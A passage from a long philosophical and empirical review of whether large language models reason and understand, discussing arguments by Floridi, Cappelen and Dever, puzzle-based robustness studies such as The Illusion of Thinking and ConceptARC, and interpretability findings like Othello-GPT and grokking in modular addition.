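Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, offer the strongest recent version of this argument, because they also explain why LLMs seem to reason. They focus on abduction, the kind of reasoning that goes from wet streets to the hypothesis that it rained.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why a car might not start on a cold morning. It mentions a weak battery and thick engine oil, then says that the battery is the most likely cause. A mechanic who said this would have thought of possible causes and chosen between them. According to Floridi and colleagues, the chatbot strings together probable sentences about car trouble. It even ends by choosing a cause because people often end their explanations that way. Their argument is roughly:

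1. An LLM generates text from learned statistical associations, without explicit logical rules or deliberate testing of hypotheses.
2. Its training text is full of explanations that people reached by abduction.
3. So its output will tend to look like abduction whether or not it performs any.
4. Generating text from learned associations is not abduction.
5. So LLMs appear to reason abductively but do not.

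The first three steps are a good reason to be wary of words like "because" and "therefore" in a chatbot's answer, but the fourth needs defending. The system chooses a token at the end of each forward pass by sampling from probabilities, but this doesn't tell us how the network arrived at those probabilities. It might or might not have done something like comparing explanations. Floridi and colleagues say that the process makes no reference to a model of the world, but they also report that researchers disagree about whether LLMs have one. If that is still an open question, the answer doesn't follow from the way LLMs generate text.

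They also object that LLMs propose explanations without checking them against reality. This is a serious practical limitation and helps explain why chatbots invent sources and medical syndromes. But by their own account, abduction supplies candidate explanations and testing comes afterwards, just as a mechanic can suggest a diagnosis over the phone without looking at the battery. Their objection that LLMs "over-abduce", guessing when a sensible person would ask for more information, is stronger, because choosing the best explanation includes noticing when none is good enough.

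Floridi and colleagues consider the objection that LLMs sometimes outperform people on reasoning tests. They reply that this is often a sign of overfitting to common patterns, and compare such a model to a student who has seen so many worked solutions that he can solve new problems in the same format but fails when a problem has an unfamiliar twist. They cite studies in which small changes to a puzzle made models fail. Their conclusion is about what LLMs are, but part of the support for it comes from tests, so better results would weaken it. Overfitting is a plausible explanation of exam scores, but a less plausible one of the Erdős result from 2026, since nobody had written a solution for the model to imitate.

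They deny that reasoning models are an exception. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 writes hidden tokens as a scratchpad, they argue, but it produces them by the same mechanism as any other tokens. That is true, but it shows that writing them isn't reasoning only if we assume, again, that nothing produced by token prediction could be reasoning.

Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that LLMs can recombine what they have learned in new ways, and that this may look like a rudimentary form of reasoning, but they prefer to call it statistical inference. Someone could call it reasoning and still agree with them about everything the model does.

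### Starting from what chatbots do

Cappelen and Dever think that all these arguments start in the wrong place. Their own argument begins with something that any user can observe:

1. ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them.
2. Anything that understands questions knows what the words mean. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and so has beliefs. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions and goals, and anything that can choose answers and actions to suit its goals can reason.
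3. So ChatGPT understands, believes, wants and reasons.

They leave consciousness aside and treat behaviour as evidence of mental states, not as what defines them. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. They therefore think the Chinese Room doesn't undermine their argument. It shows at most that something without a mind could give good answers, which is compatible with good answers being evidence of a mind.

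They defend the links in the second premise by imagining a man called Adam who agrees that a chatbot told him the capital of Spain but denies that the chatbot knows it. Adam can't treat people this way, because teachers set tests on the assumption that correct answers show what students know. If he makes an exception for chatbots, he must give a reason.

The obvious objection to their first premise is that ordinary descriptions can be mistaken or not meant literally. Searle pointed out in 1980 that people say an automatic door "knows when to open", which doesn't show that doors know anything. Cappelen and Dever argue that talk about ChatGPT isn't metaphor or pretence. They also claim that people detect minds with well over 99 per cent accuracy, since we almost never mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a machine.

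Their hardest case is ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that used simple rules to produce canned replies. They say it fooled people only briefly, if at all. In one transcript, a vice-president who didn't know he was talking to a program lost patience after four of its sentences.

Still, the figure of 99 per cent comes from people, animals and household objects. Until recently, anything that could hold a long conversation was a person, so we never had to distinguish conversation from whatever normally produces it. LLMs learned from human conversation, so this cue might mislead us in their case. Cappelen and Dever raise a version of this worry and reply that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies. But a writer who invents such a creature has usually already decided that it has a mind.

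They also stress that hundreds of millions of people have judged, over billions of interactions, that ChatGPT understands them, and they think this far outweighs what a few philosophers and linguists feel about a "weird little story about an octopus". The numbers would matter if the judgments were independent. But if people all rely on the same cue, they can all make the same mistake, as people did when they watched the sun cross the sky and concluded that it circled the earth.

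The links in the second premise can also be used to argue the opposite way. If answering a question requires beliefs, then someone with good reason to think that LLMs have none can conclude that they don't really answer questions, and only produce text that serves us as an answer. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge this move. They can fairly demand that anyone who makes it name the feature LLMs supposedly lack, and show that a mind requires it and that LLMs lack it, but many dismissals of LLMs do none of these things.

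### Seven kinds of parrot

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* (2026) separates the phrase "stochastic parrot" into seven claims. It objects that people with different views can all endorse the phrase, and that a critic who loses the argument about one claim can move to another without admitting it. The table gives the post's verdict on each claim and the kind of evidence that could count against it.

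| Claim about LLMs | What could count against it | The post's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| They are Markov chains over tokens | Internal states that do more than record which tokens follow which | Dead |
| Their competence is brittle pattern-matching | Reliable success on unfamiliar problems | Ill or dead |
| They lack the internal process that reasoning requires | Finding that process in a model | Ill or dead |
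| They cannot genuinely update beliefs | Appropriate revision in response to new evidence | Dead |
| They have no goals of their own | Goals that persist across situations | Ill |
| They have no social role in which they answer for their claims | Nothing about the model alone | Caged and unkillable |
| They lack a non-computational ingredient, such as a soul | Nothing | Unkillable |

Some of these verdicts are too confident. Højer's description of an LLM as a Markov kernel is mathematically correct, so in one sense the first claim is true. The idea that has been refuted is that an LLM is like the simple language models of 2010, which relied on counts of short word sequences. The claim about updating beliefs is not clearly refuted either. An LLM can change its answer when a user gives it new evidence, but people can disagree about whether a revision that ends with the conversation counts as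 updating a belief. The list also has no separate entry for grounding, although Bender and Koller's argument is mainly about that.

Testing models cannot settle the last two claims in the table, for different reasons. Some philosophers hold that reasoning partly consists in giving reasons to other people and being answerable for them. By that standard, a flawless reasoner would fail if nobody held it to account, and it could pass later, without changing, if people began to do so. The claim about a missing ingredient is compatible with any discovery. It might still be true, but nothing an LLM achieves or fails to do is evidence for or against it.

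The claim about internal processes can be tested if it specifies which processes reasoning requires. Marcus thinks that reasoning requires explicit manipulation of symbols, with variables and rules, and predicts that systems without it will generalise poorly. Researchers can look for this machinery in a model and test the prediction. A critic who rejects every process that researchers find, without ever saying what would qualify, is restating the claim about a missing ingredient.

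## Do language models handle cases they have not seen?

If an LLM has learned general procedures and does not just retrieve familiar text, it should cope with new problems. Researchers therefore test LLMs on problems the models have probably not met before, but a problem can be new in several ways:

- It can be a new instance of a familiar type. The sum 48,213 + 9,077 may appear nowhere in the training text, but a great many similar sums do.
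- It can be a familiar task with changed rules, such as addition in base nine.
- It can be longer than the familiar versions, such as a sum of two 60-digit numbers.
- It can be a problem nobody has solved, so that there is no solution to memorise.

An unseen case is out-of-distribution only if it differs in kind from the training examples. A new five-digit sum does not, and an unsolved problem may not either, since well-known methods may be enough to solve it. Millière and Buckner contrast interpolation between familiar cases with extrapolation, which means making predictions where there are few or no training examples.

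Developers of the leading models do not publish their training text, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a right answer involved interpolation or extrapolation. Researchers can be sure only when they choose the training text themselves. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models only on text in which subjects stand next to their verbs, as in "the keys are here". The models still made verbs agree with their subjects in new sentences where many words separated them, which is extrapolation, though only in grammar.

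### Contamination and shortcuts

Contamination, the presence of test material in the training text, can make a model seem to solve a new problem when it has already seen it. It is hard to rule out, because a web page may discuss a test question without copying it exactly. Comparing results from different years can reveal it. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models on the 2024 and 2025 exams of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. People scored higher on the 2025 exam, which suggests that it was easier, but the models scored lower. One explanation is that the models had seen more of the 2024 problems in training.

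Test designers can avoid contamination by keeping their questions secret or writing new ones, but this does not remove shortcuts. If the wording of a question gives away the answer, as in the test that a system passed without seeing the diagrams, a secret question in the same style will give it away too. To detect a shortcut, researchers have to change the questions so that the pattern no longer leads to the right answer.

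### Familiar problems with changes

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models familiar tasks with one rule changed, which they called counterfactual tasks. These included chess with the knights and bishops in each other's starting places, and addition in base nine. Base-nine addition works like ordinary addition, except that you carry at nine instead of ten. To add 48 and 77, you first add eight and seven to get fifteen, which is one nine and six, so you write 6 and carry 1. Four, seven and the carried one make twelve, which is one nine and three, so the answer is 136.

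The models did better than chance on these tasks, but consistently worse than on the ordinary versions. We would expect roughly this result if they combined some general procedure with steps that worked only for familiar cases.

In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic. According to *LPDS* (2026), they turned 100 word problems from a popular test of grade-school mathematics into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. Scores fell when only the numbers changed. Adding a single irrelevant clause reduced accuracy by up to 65 per cent, according to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026). In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of those picked on the last day are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total, although their size doesn't affect the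 count.

Part of the effect may have been due to chance. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the comparison between original and altered problems with proper significance tests, and examined whether the altered problems contained larger numbers, which would make the arithmetic harder. For five models, the difference disappeared under every prompt tested. But the paper covered only older models with fewer than 30 billion weights, so its results are more relevant to the 2024 study than to current systems.

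Stronger models in 2026 cope much better. *Measuring Stability* changed the same 100 problems in seven ways, with increasing severity, and the stronger models largely coped with changes to wording and format. They did much worse on problems with no answer, where models tended to give one anyway. They did especially badly when a problem contained an impossible premise, such as a farmer selling 15 of her 12 sheep.

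*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered AIME mathematics problems in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3 per cent for GPT-5.4, 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The accuracy of some open-weight models, which anyone can download, fell to zero on the harshest changes. But many of the changes distorted the text, for instance by encoding it visually, and all the models handled changes of meaning relatively well. A model that can't decode the text may still be able to solve the problem, so Claude's large drop is weak evidence about its mathematical ability.

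Surveys of failures need similar caution. Song and colleagues found that changing the order or framing of information can alter a model's answer, and that minor rewording can make models fail false-belief tests. They call some failures fundamental, meaning intrinsic to how LLMs are built. But they also report that newer models, built in broadly the same way, pass many of the standard false-belief tests that GPT-3 failed. We also cannot use a survey of failures to estimate how often models fail, because it leaves out the successes.

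### The Illusion of Thinking

Shojaee and colleagues, who also worked at Apple, chose four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg for temporary storage. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may sit on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, rows of red and blue checkers swap sides by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is present. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

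"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its long chain of thought, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and an attempt failed if it included an illegal move.

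On the easiest puzzles, the models without a long chain of thought did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds scored zero on hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

Three other findings suggested that the models did not collapse simply because the puzzles were harder. The models wrote longer chains of thought as puzzles got harder, but near the point of collapse they started to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. When given the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, they still failed at about the same puzzle size. Claude could also produce around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, making its first error as early as move 4 of 11.

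Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web, so the models may have seen few of them. If so, familiarity with the puzzle matters more than the number of moves, as we would expect if the models lacked a general method. But River Crossing also requires more search, since there are usually several legal crossings and many of them don't lead toward a solution.

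### Whether the test was fair

Lawsen (2025) published a comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, within days, and credits Claude Opus with writing most of it. The comment was most clearly right about River Crossing. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, so Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve unsolvable cases. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those cases, and point out that the models already failed with three pairs.

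Lawsen's main complaint was about the length of the required answers. One model had written that it would stop listing moves "to avoid making this too long", which he took as evidence that the models knew the pattern and chose not to write it all out. He instead asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. That solution has 32,767 moves, and listing them would take more than 300,000 tokens at his estimate of ten tokens per move. The models wrote correct programs in under 5,000 tokens, but he ran too few trials to give reliable success rates.

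The programs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the models have probably seen many programs that solve it. Reproducing one does not show that a model can work out the moves. But the models also had trouble when Apple gave them the algorithm. Together with the programs, this suggests that finding a method was not the main difficulty.

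Apple's answer on length is stronger. At ten tokens per move, eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit of 64,000, which would be enough for 12 disks. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, but says the models may have stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write. Stopping early would leave a list of moves that is correct but too short. Instead, the models made illegal moves. The first typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with ten.

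### Small errors over many moves

The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and errors are independent, it solves the puzzle with probability p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per move, it would succeed about 77 per cent of the time with eight disks and 36 per cent with ten. A sharp drop in success on larger puzzles can therefore come from a small error rate per move that is the same at every size.

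A constant error rate can explain why the models eventually fail as disks are added, but not why they were so reliable just before that point. R1 succeeded on only 18.2 per cent of its attempts at eight disks. At a constant rate, this implies about 99.33 per cent accuracy per move, so R1 should solve five disks, which take 31 moves, only about 81 per cent of the time. Similarly, a rate of one error in 50 moves would fit a first error around move 50, but it would cause nearly half of all attempts at five disks to fail, and Claude solved five disks almost every time.

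Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, reach the same conclusion from much more data. They tested R1 and two Gemini models with about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, including arithmetic and the Tower of Hanoi, and found that a constant, independent error rate did not fit the results well. In their account, the attention mechanism gives slightly too much or too little weight to parts of the text. These inaccuracies add up as the text gets longer, and the model produces a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold.

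Their formula has two adjustable numbers. One, r, measures the noise, and the other, q, is roughly the number of wrong tokens that could plausibly replace the right one. When q is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)), where c is the length of the task. The table compares this curve with constant error rates. I chose r to make the curve match R1's score at eight disks, so this is an illustration and not a fit from their paper.

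| Disks | Moves | 99.9% accuracy per move | 99.33% accuracy per move | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 81% | almost 100% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 43% | 56% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 18% | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 3% | 5% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.1% | 1% |

When errors accumulate, a model can solve the puzzle almost every time with five disks and almost never with nine. Critics had suggested that an unlucky draw was bound to spoil a long answer, because software normally draws tokens at random. Shojaee and colleagues checked this by making R1 always take the most probable token, and it still collapsed at eight disks. Unlucky draws therefore don't explain that collapse, but errors in the probabilities themselves, which Raju and Netrapalli describe, still could.

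In their Tower of Hanoi test, Raju and Netrapalli labelled the disks randomly so that the models could not recite a memorised list of moves, and told the models how to work out which disk to move at each step. Accuracy collapsed, as it had in Shojaee and colleagues' tests at Apple. Raju and Netrapalli argue that this was not a failure of reasoning, because the instructions left nothing to reason about. Shojaee and colleagues count carrying out logical steps reliably as part of reasoning, so the two groups disagree partly about what "reasoning" means.

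A good fit does not prove that attention is the cause, because other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. The formula also did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all. Raju and Netrapalli suspect the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, because the formula worked again when they made the model add digit by digit. If they are right, the model could follow a general procedure when told to but did not reliably do so by itself. This matters if reasoning means following one procedure whatever the content.

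### Whether newer models still fail

Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were wrong and came from a quirk in how developers trained models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue". He gave no data and said it would be interesting to revisit the results, which suggests he was not relying on a published repeat of the experiment.

Tests suggest that the problem persisted in models released after early 2025, though the models tested are no longer the newest. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles of adjustable complexity, such as the Tower of Hanoi. It reports that performance drops sharply once a puzzle requires a model to keep track of too many steps. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026)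 found that two leading models still failed on problems with many dependent steps when they could not run code.

These results don't refute Bubeck's claim, which is about later models, but they make it reasonable to ask whether the limit has disappeared or moved. Kambhampati thinks newer training has pushed it further out, unevenly. Testing this would require running the later models without tools on puzzles of increasing size. If they solve the eight-disk puzzle that earlier models failed but fail at eleven disks, both men could cite the result as support.

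### Right answers from unintended rules

A correct answer to a new problem can still come from a shortcut. Mitchell and her colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute examined this with puzzles based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the computer scientist François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids in which the same rule changes the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

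In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on 480 simpler puzzles of this kind, built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". The models had to give the rule as well as the grid. With the grids written out as numbers and a medium amount of reasoning, o3 got 77.1 per cent right, compared with 73 per cent for people.

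With tools available, o3 and Gemini each gave a rule that was wrong, or not the one the designers intended, for about 27 per cent of the grids they got right. The figure was about 19 per cent for Claude and about 7 per cent for people, although the researchers could not classify roughly 19 per cent of the rules that people gave for correct answers.

The correct rule in one puzzle was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each color, and remove the first two shapes on the list. This worked for the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The numbers for the colors were arbitrary, so no person looking at the picture would have used them.

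People saw pictures while the models read numbers, so people given numbers might have found the same shortcuts as the models. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They say the comparison is good enough for their purpose, which is to question whether a high score shows a humanlike grasp of concepts. A model's stated rule may also differ from the process that produced its grid, but the grid at least matched the rule in over 90 per cent of the cases they checked.

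When the models received images instead, o3's score fell to 29.2 per cent even with tools, but the model stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles. The score therefore underestimated its grasp of the rules, because o3 sometimes identified the rule but could not draw the result.

The models in that study date from 2025. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested newer open-weight models on 1,600 new puzzles built around the same 16 concepts. Each puzzle had ten test grids, so that a rule that worked on one grid by luck would be more likely to fail on another. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48 per cent of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles.

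The best model seems to have had a reliable rule for some puzzles and an unreliable one for many others. If it had either known a puzzle's rule and applied it perfectly or not known it at all, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63 per cent of puzzles. If it had had the same chance of success on every grid, whatever the puzzle, it would have done so in about 1 per cent. The actual figure was between these two. The model scored 83 per cent on finding a center but only 33 per cent on counting.

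### Tests with no answers to copy

Models have done much better in other results. In May 2025, leading models scored about 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC. OpenAI reported a score of 95.0 per cent in its results for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026. That is OpenAI's own figure, and it does not show which rules the model used. Beger and colleagues also report preliminary experiments in which models seemed to rely on the usual way of writing the grids as numbers, in both ARC-AGI-2 and the original ARC.

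Each puzzle in such a test may be new, but it belongs to a type that is now familiar. Mondorf and colleagues wrote a program that can generate thousands of similar puzzles, and a developer could do the same to train a model. A jump from 3 to 95 per cent therefore shows that a model can learn to solve new puzzles of this type, but not how it would do on a type it had never practised. ARC-AGI-3, a later version that uses interactive environments, is partly an attempt to test that.

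FrontierMath consists of mathematics problems that specialists wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. When the hardest group, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. Epoch later found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news site, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected set and later solved the one problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores on it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

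The two scores come from different versions of the test, but correcting some faulty questions cannot explain most of the rise. Contamination is a more serious worry, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems. Even without that access, a model could reach a correct answer through an argument with a gap, because the answers are numbers or other objects that a program can check.

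Open problems avoid the worry about leaked answers, because a model cannot have memorised a solution that nobody has found. Epoch has a FrontierMath set of 68 open problems associated with Erdős. Mathematicians occasionally discover that a problem listed as open was solved years ago in an obscure paper, so someone has to search the literature before crediting the model with a new solution.

The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture is the strongest single piece of evidence that LLMs can handle cases they have not seen. Outside mathematicians checked the argument, so the result does not depend on OpenAI's scoring, and no earlier disproof existed for the model to copy. This rules out the view that LLMs can only reproduce solutions from their training text, but it does not rule out Kambhampati's view that they piece together familiar steps, because the proof uses known tools.

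The checks also covered only the proof, not the process that produced it. According to Quanta Magazine, the chain of thought that OpenAI released was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model, so outsiders cannot tell from it how the model searched for the proof. One published success is also little evidence of how reliable the model is, but reliability is a separate question from whether it can do mathematics. A mathematician who proves one famous theorem and fails at a hundred others can still do mathematics.

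### When people fail in the same way

Defenders of LLMs often reply that people fail too. One well-known example is belief bias, in which people are slower to notice that an argument is invalid when they believe its conclusion. Many people think "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" is a good argument. Hardly anyone accepts "All insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; so mice are insects", which has the same invalid form.

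The Wason selection task shows a similar effect of content. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose the cards you must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people leave out the 7, and many choose the 4, which cannot break the rule.

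People do far better with the drinking version, although the logic is the same. The rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16. People turn over the beer and the 16.

In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues gave people and language models the same kinds of problem, including syllogisms and the Wason task. People and models both did better when the content supported the logic than when it conflicted with it. The study used older models, but the result suggests that sensitivity to content shouldn't by itself disqualify models as reasoners, since it doesn't disqualify people.

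The similarity does not show that people and models reason in the same way. Song and colleagues note that models may inherit human biases from their training text. A model could therefore copy a human error without sharing its cause. Models also make some errors that people rarely or never make. Few people would subtract the small kiwis, and no one would sort colored shapes by the numbers in a computer file.

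The reply is also weaker in cases where people would succeed if they took their time. Shojaee and colleagues did not test people on the Tower of Hanoi. Someone with a pencil and the algorithm might well make a mistake in 255 moves, but she could look at the pegs, see a large disk on a small one, and go back. A model that writes out an illegal move and carries on has failed to apply a rule it was given. Carrying on is better evidence of a missing ability than the mistake itself, because a fallible reasoner gets through a long problem by noticing and correcting errors.

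How much a failure counts against a model depends on what else could explain it. If the puzzle is impossible, the answer is too long for the model to output, or the text is scrambled, the failure is almost no evidence about reasoning. If the model solves the same problem with different names but fails when someone adds an irrelevant clause, it probably lacks the general procedure, or at least does not use it consistently. One correct answer could likewise come from memory or a shortcut, but those explanations are much less plausible if the model keeps succeeding as the numbers, wording and length change.

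## What has been found inside the models

Because a model's answers don't show how it produced them, researchers look for the method inside the network. They can record every number the network computes, change some of them and run it again, which nobody can do with a whole brain. In this research, called mechanistic interpretability, they try to find circuits, the parts of a network that cause a particular behaviour.

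The results matter most to model-based accounts of understanding and to definitions of reasoning that require a certain kind of process. Some of the clearest results come from toy models, small networks that researchers train on a single artificial task. A toy model can show what this type of network can learn, but not what Claude or ChatGPT has learned.

### Probes, interventions and errors

A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is" may do so because it represents the subject as plural. Millière and Buckner use this example to explain what such a claim requires.

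The internal state must carry the information. To check this, researchers run the model on many sentences, record the numbers at one layer, and train a simple program called a probe to tell from them whether the subject is singular or plural. A linear probe computes w·x + b, where x is the list of numbers, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A positive score might mean plural and a negative one singular. If the probe also works on new sentences, that layer contains the information.

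A model might not use the information its internal state contains. To test whether it does, researchers intervene, for instance by erasing the information about grammatical number and leaving the rest of the state alone. When Lasri and colleagues did this in 2022, the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

The state must also be able to be wrong before we can call it a representation. A frog's brain may occasionally respond to a bee in the same way it responds to a fly. We can call this a mistake only if the response has the function of detecting flies. Defenders of grounding in LLMs argue that training can give a model's internal states such functions.

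Once researchers have established such a function, they can also investigate errors. If the model gives a singular subject a plural verb, they can check whether the probe classifies the state as plural, then shift the state towards singular. If it does, and the shift makes the verb singular, the model probably made the mistake because it misrepresented the subject.

### One bridge under many descriptions

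In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat understanding as grasping connections and sort the findings into three tiers. Conceptual understanding means connecting different appearances of the same thing. State-of-the-world understanding means connecting things through facts about how they relate, and may include tracking changes. Principled understanding means replacing a collection of facts with a rule that unifies them.

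Their main example of the first tier comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released to the public. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues looked for its features, which are directions in the space of a layer's activity that correspond to something in the input. Features are hard to find because a model seems to store more of them than it has neurons, so each neuron contributes to many. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the layer's activity using a much larger set of units. It was trained to reconstruct the original activity while keeping most of its units near zero. The researchers could then examine which inputs activated each unit.

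One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was its name, a description such as "the colored bridge in SF", text in another language or a picture. Its strongest responses were all to this bridge, so it was not simply a feature for bridges or landmarks.

Templeton and colleagues also amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Claude then steered conversations on any topic back to the bridge. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Normally it would have replied that it was an AI with no physical form.

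So the feature affects what the model writes, but setting it to ten times its normal maximum is better evidence of what it can do than of how much Claude ordinarily relies on it. Researchers disagree about whether sparse autoencoders reliably find a model's own features, since some of the results may be statistical artefacts. Later work has found similar features. In 2025 Tarng and colleagues described one for eyes that responded to the word for "eye" in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley face, and to code that draws an eye.

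On a model-based account, this is evidence of a modest kind of understanding, the ability to recognise one thing under many descriptions. It doesn't show that Claude understands why the bridge stays up.

### A board that nobody showed the model

The best-known example of the second tier is Othello-GPT, a toy model from 2023. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in the board game Othello from lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5". The training data did not include the board or the rules. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can flip discs in several directions, so the list of moves does not directly show who holds a given square.

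The model almost always predicted legal moves, even in games with an opening the researchers had removed from its training data. Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity. Linear probes did badly, but more complicated ones misread as few as 1.7 per cent of squares.

This left room for doubt, because a complicated probe might be computing the board position itself instead of reading it from the model. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a clever enough program could locate the jet streams from a climate model's activity, although nobody would say the climate model understands them. Later that year, Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT represents the board in a simpler way. Earlier linear probes had been trained to detect black and white discs, but the model distinguishes the discs of the player about to move from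 the opponent's. When the researchers trained linear probes to detect "mine" and "yours" instead, the probes read the board almost perfectly.

Li and colleagues also flipped a disc on the model's internal board, and Nanda and colleagues erased one. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one. Othello-GPT therefore has a world model in the minimal sense of an internal structure that matches the board and guides its predictions.

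Later studies found a large collection of local rules for updating the board, some of which conflict, so the model does not seem to have a single procedure. One rule, for example, updates particular squares only if someone plays A4 while certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Some neurons track how far the game has progressed and make moves that are common at that stage more likely. Near the end of a game, the model seems to rely less on its board and more on such shortcuts. There is no evidence that it tries out future moves on its internal board, as a person planning a game would.

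In 2024, Vafa and colleagues found a more serious problem in a toy model they had trained on New York taxi routes. Its directions were nearly always valid, but the street map they reconstructed from those directions included streets that could not exist. The model also handled detours badly. By Woodward's standard this is a failure of understanding, because someone who understands the street plan can answer questions like "what if this street were closed?"

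The evidence for ordinary LLMs is less complete. In 2025 Yuan and Søgaard repeated the Othello work with larger, newer language models and found similar internal representations of the board. Other researchers have trained probes that read latitude and longitude from Llama-2, a general-purpose LLM, but a successful probe does not by itself show that the model uses a map. Research from 2025 on Claude 3.5 shows how a model may connect facts without a map. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway promotes sports in general, another promotes basketball because of the name, and their combined effect produces the answer.

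### How a network learned that 70 + 60 = 17

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 113, you subtract 113 from any sum that is 113 or more, so 70 + 60 = 130 becomes 17. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network that LLMs use, on examples of such sums without giving it the rule.

At first the network memorised the training examples. It soon got them all right but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums jumped to nearly 100 per cent. A researcher discovered this delayed jump after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. Researchers call it grokking, after a word for deep understanding in a Robert Heinlein novel.

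By examining the weights and disabling parts of the network, Nanda and colleagues worked out its method. For 70 + 60, it amounts to this:

1. Turn each number into a position on a circle with 113 steps. The number 70 is 70/113 of a full turn, or about 223.0 degrees, and 60 is about 191.2 degrees.
2. Describe each position by its cosine and sine. These are about −0.73 and −0.68 for 70, and −0.98 and −0.19 for 60.
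3. Combine them with the formulas cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b and sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b. The results, about 0.59 and 0.81, describe a position at 54.2 degrees. The two turns add up to 414.2 degrees, which is the same position after one full circle, so no separate step is needed to subtract 113.
4. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the position from step 3. The number 17 lies at 54.2 degrees, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.

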